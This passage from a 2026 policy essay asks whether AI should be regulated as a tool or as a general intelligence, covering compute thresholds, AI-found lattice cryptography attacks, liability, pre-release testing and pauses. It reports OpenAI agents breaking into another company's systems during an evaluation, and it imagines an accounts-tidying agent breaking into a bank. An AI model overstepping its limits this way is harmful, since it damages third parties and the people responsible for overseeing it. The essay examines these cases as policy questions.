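Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave regulators a reason to revisit these numbers in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. California's count also includes it, so the two figures are comparable.

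This doesn't exempt Anthropic from California's law. A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains a single model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models may well have exceeded the threshold. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a report on a new model and reporting critical incidents, apply only to models above the threshold. A serious incident involving a smaller model might therefore go unreported, and a company that trained only efficient models could avoid the law altogether.

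The problem grows as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes C₀ operations today will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{\,t}}$$

after t years. An ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. It would fall below even the European threshold in about 15 months.

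Ability also comes from sources other than training. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used a great deal of computing after training, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Neither gain increased the number used in the laws.

Lowering the threshold would cover more models but raise costs for some developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, thinks a cutoff of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He said leading models use about 100 times that much computing, though Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. The cost to small developers is still a fair concern, and a revenue threshold is one way to address it. But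 a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model without reaching $500 million in revenue.

Regulators could measure ability and use more directly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. These figures would be useful under either reading, but outsiders need a way to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how difficult this is. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

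### Why cryptography doesn't need the label

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points that you can reach by combining a few basic steps. For example, if the steps are (5, 3) and (3, 2), taking the first twice forwards and the second three times backwards brings you to (1, 0), one unit from the start. Finding the point closest to the start is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in hundreds. Many systems designed to resist quantum computers rely on problems of this kind being hard.

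One of the papers describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes it as a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size n, this could mean about n raised to the power log₂ n steps. If n is 1,024, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, but 2¹⁰⁰ is still far too many to carry out. The group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the main US standards. The group expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue switching to quantum-resistant systems.

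The companies had also told the US government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these weaknesses are separate from the lattice results, and that US officials urged a faster switch but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement* of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

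A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why the switch can be urgent long before an attack works. If data must stay secret for x years, switching to a safer system takes y years, and a working attack is z years away, there is a problem whenever

$$x + y > z$$

Suppose that medical records must stay private for ten years, a hospital needs eight years to switch encryption, and the attack arrives in 15 years. Records that the hospital sends just before it finishes switching will be exposed for the last three of their ten years, because someone can copy them when they are sent and decrypt them later, and a software update can't protect those copies.

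This calculation doesn't depend on how general the AI is. The switch would be just as urgent if a model could find attacks on encryption but failed at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences over restrictions, so they should welcome the switch as much as Yudkowsky does.

The two readings affect how broad any restriction on research should be. If the ability is narrow, limiting work on cryptography may deal with most of the danger, but if it is general, the same model may next find something equally dangerous in a field nobody has thought to restrict. Under either reading, a ban on cryptography research would also block useful work, such as the other three lattice papers, which support the security of some systems. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no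 one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, careful disclosure and faster repairs are safer than relying on secrecy.

### Who answers for what an agent does

California sued OpenAI in November after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state says the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

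On the tool reading, an agent is equipment. Its maker is responsible for a faulty design and its operator for careless use, and here OpenAI was both maker and operator. On the intelligence reading, an agent is more like an employee. Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if no manager ordered it. OpenAI could therefore be liable on either reading.

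Whether an agent is considered a tool or an intelligence matters more when a customer operates it. Suppose a small firm asks an agent to tidy its accounts, and the agent breaks into a bank's computers to check a figure. If the agent is equipment, the firm's responsibility resembles that of a driver who lost control of a car. But if the agent chooses its own intermediate goals, the firm could hardly have predicted this one, and the developer was in a much better position to prevent it. Under the intelligence reading, more of the responsibility therefore falls on developers.

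California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by saying that it caused a harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but that argument gets harder to make when a company advertises its model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Independent audits could help courts decide what precautions were reasonable. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system of approved auditors. An audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This seems a reasonable compromise, because an auditor can check known dangers under either reading but can't promise to have anticipated everything a general ability might do.

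### Access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes what followed as licensing in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

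If AI is a tool, 30 days of testing could be enough. Testers would work through a list of dangerous uses, such as attacks on software or help with biological weapons, and check for safeguards against each. If AI is a new kind of intelligence, any such list would be incomplete, so testers would need more time and freedom to explore. They would also have reason to start earlier, because a company may use a model internally for months before release.

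The cryptography results support earlier access even if AI is a tool, because an internal model found them. California may go in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An emergency shutdown is easy to defend under either reading, because it responds to a danger that has already appeared. Requiring approval before every release is harder to defend if AI is a tool, since it would delay many harmless uses.

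### Pausing or slowing development

The case for a general pause depends more on which reading is right than the case for any other measure does. If AI is a collection of separate abilities, stopping all progress to prevent harm from a few of them is wasteful. If one general ability is growing, rules aimed at particular uses may always come too late.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a middle course. Companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One way to set such limits is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It is the average surprisal of the text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th of N pieces of text, the loss in bits is

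$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$$

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a loss of three bits, and one that gives it one in four has a loss of two. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in mathematics or hacking. A loss limit makes most sense if prediction reflects a general ability that later training only directs, a view closer to the intelligence reading.

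Governments could instead limit computing, but they would first have to find the chips. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. About 29,000 such chips could do it in 100 days, and after a sixfold improvement in efficiency, fewer than 5,000 could train an equally capable system in that time. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements, including one called Plan A, that rely on monitoring large computing sites. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still need much more computing. Kaplan's figures therefore imply that a pause would gain less time, though it could still gain some.

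A limit on automated AI research is easier to justify under both readings, since even a tool could speed up that research. The California recommendations include the power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for this development, with quarterly adjustments. Limiting the share is odd, since a company that doubled its total computing could double the amount it uses for self-improvement without exceeding the cap. Regulators would also need a workable way to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary programming.

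### Which measures depend on the answer

| Measure | Reading it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Either | They reveal failures whatever caused them |
| Independent checks on companies' safety claims | Either | Companies hold most of the evidence |
| A faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption | Either | One narrow ability is enough to break a system |
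| Making companies answer for their agents | Either | Tools and employees both leave someone responsible |
| Power to shut down a system in an emergency | Either | It responds to a danger that has already appeared |
| Limits on automated AI research | Either, but the case is stronger on the intelligence reading | A tool could speed up research with checkable results |
| Encouraging open releases of the most capable models | Tool | It spreads defences, but nobody can recall a general system that proves dangerous |
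| Testing only for a fixed list of dangerous uses | Tool | It assumes that people can name the dangers in advance |
| Keeping the most capable models in a few companies' hands | Intelligence | The danger has to outweigh the loss of competition and resilience |
| A general pause on more capable models | Intelligence | Narrower limits would be enough if dangerous abilities were separate |
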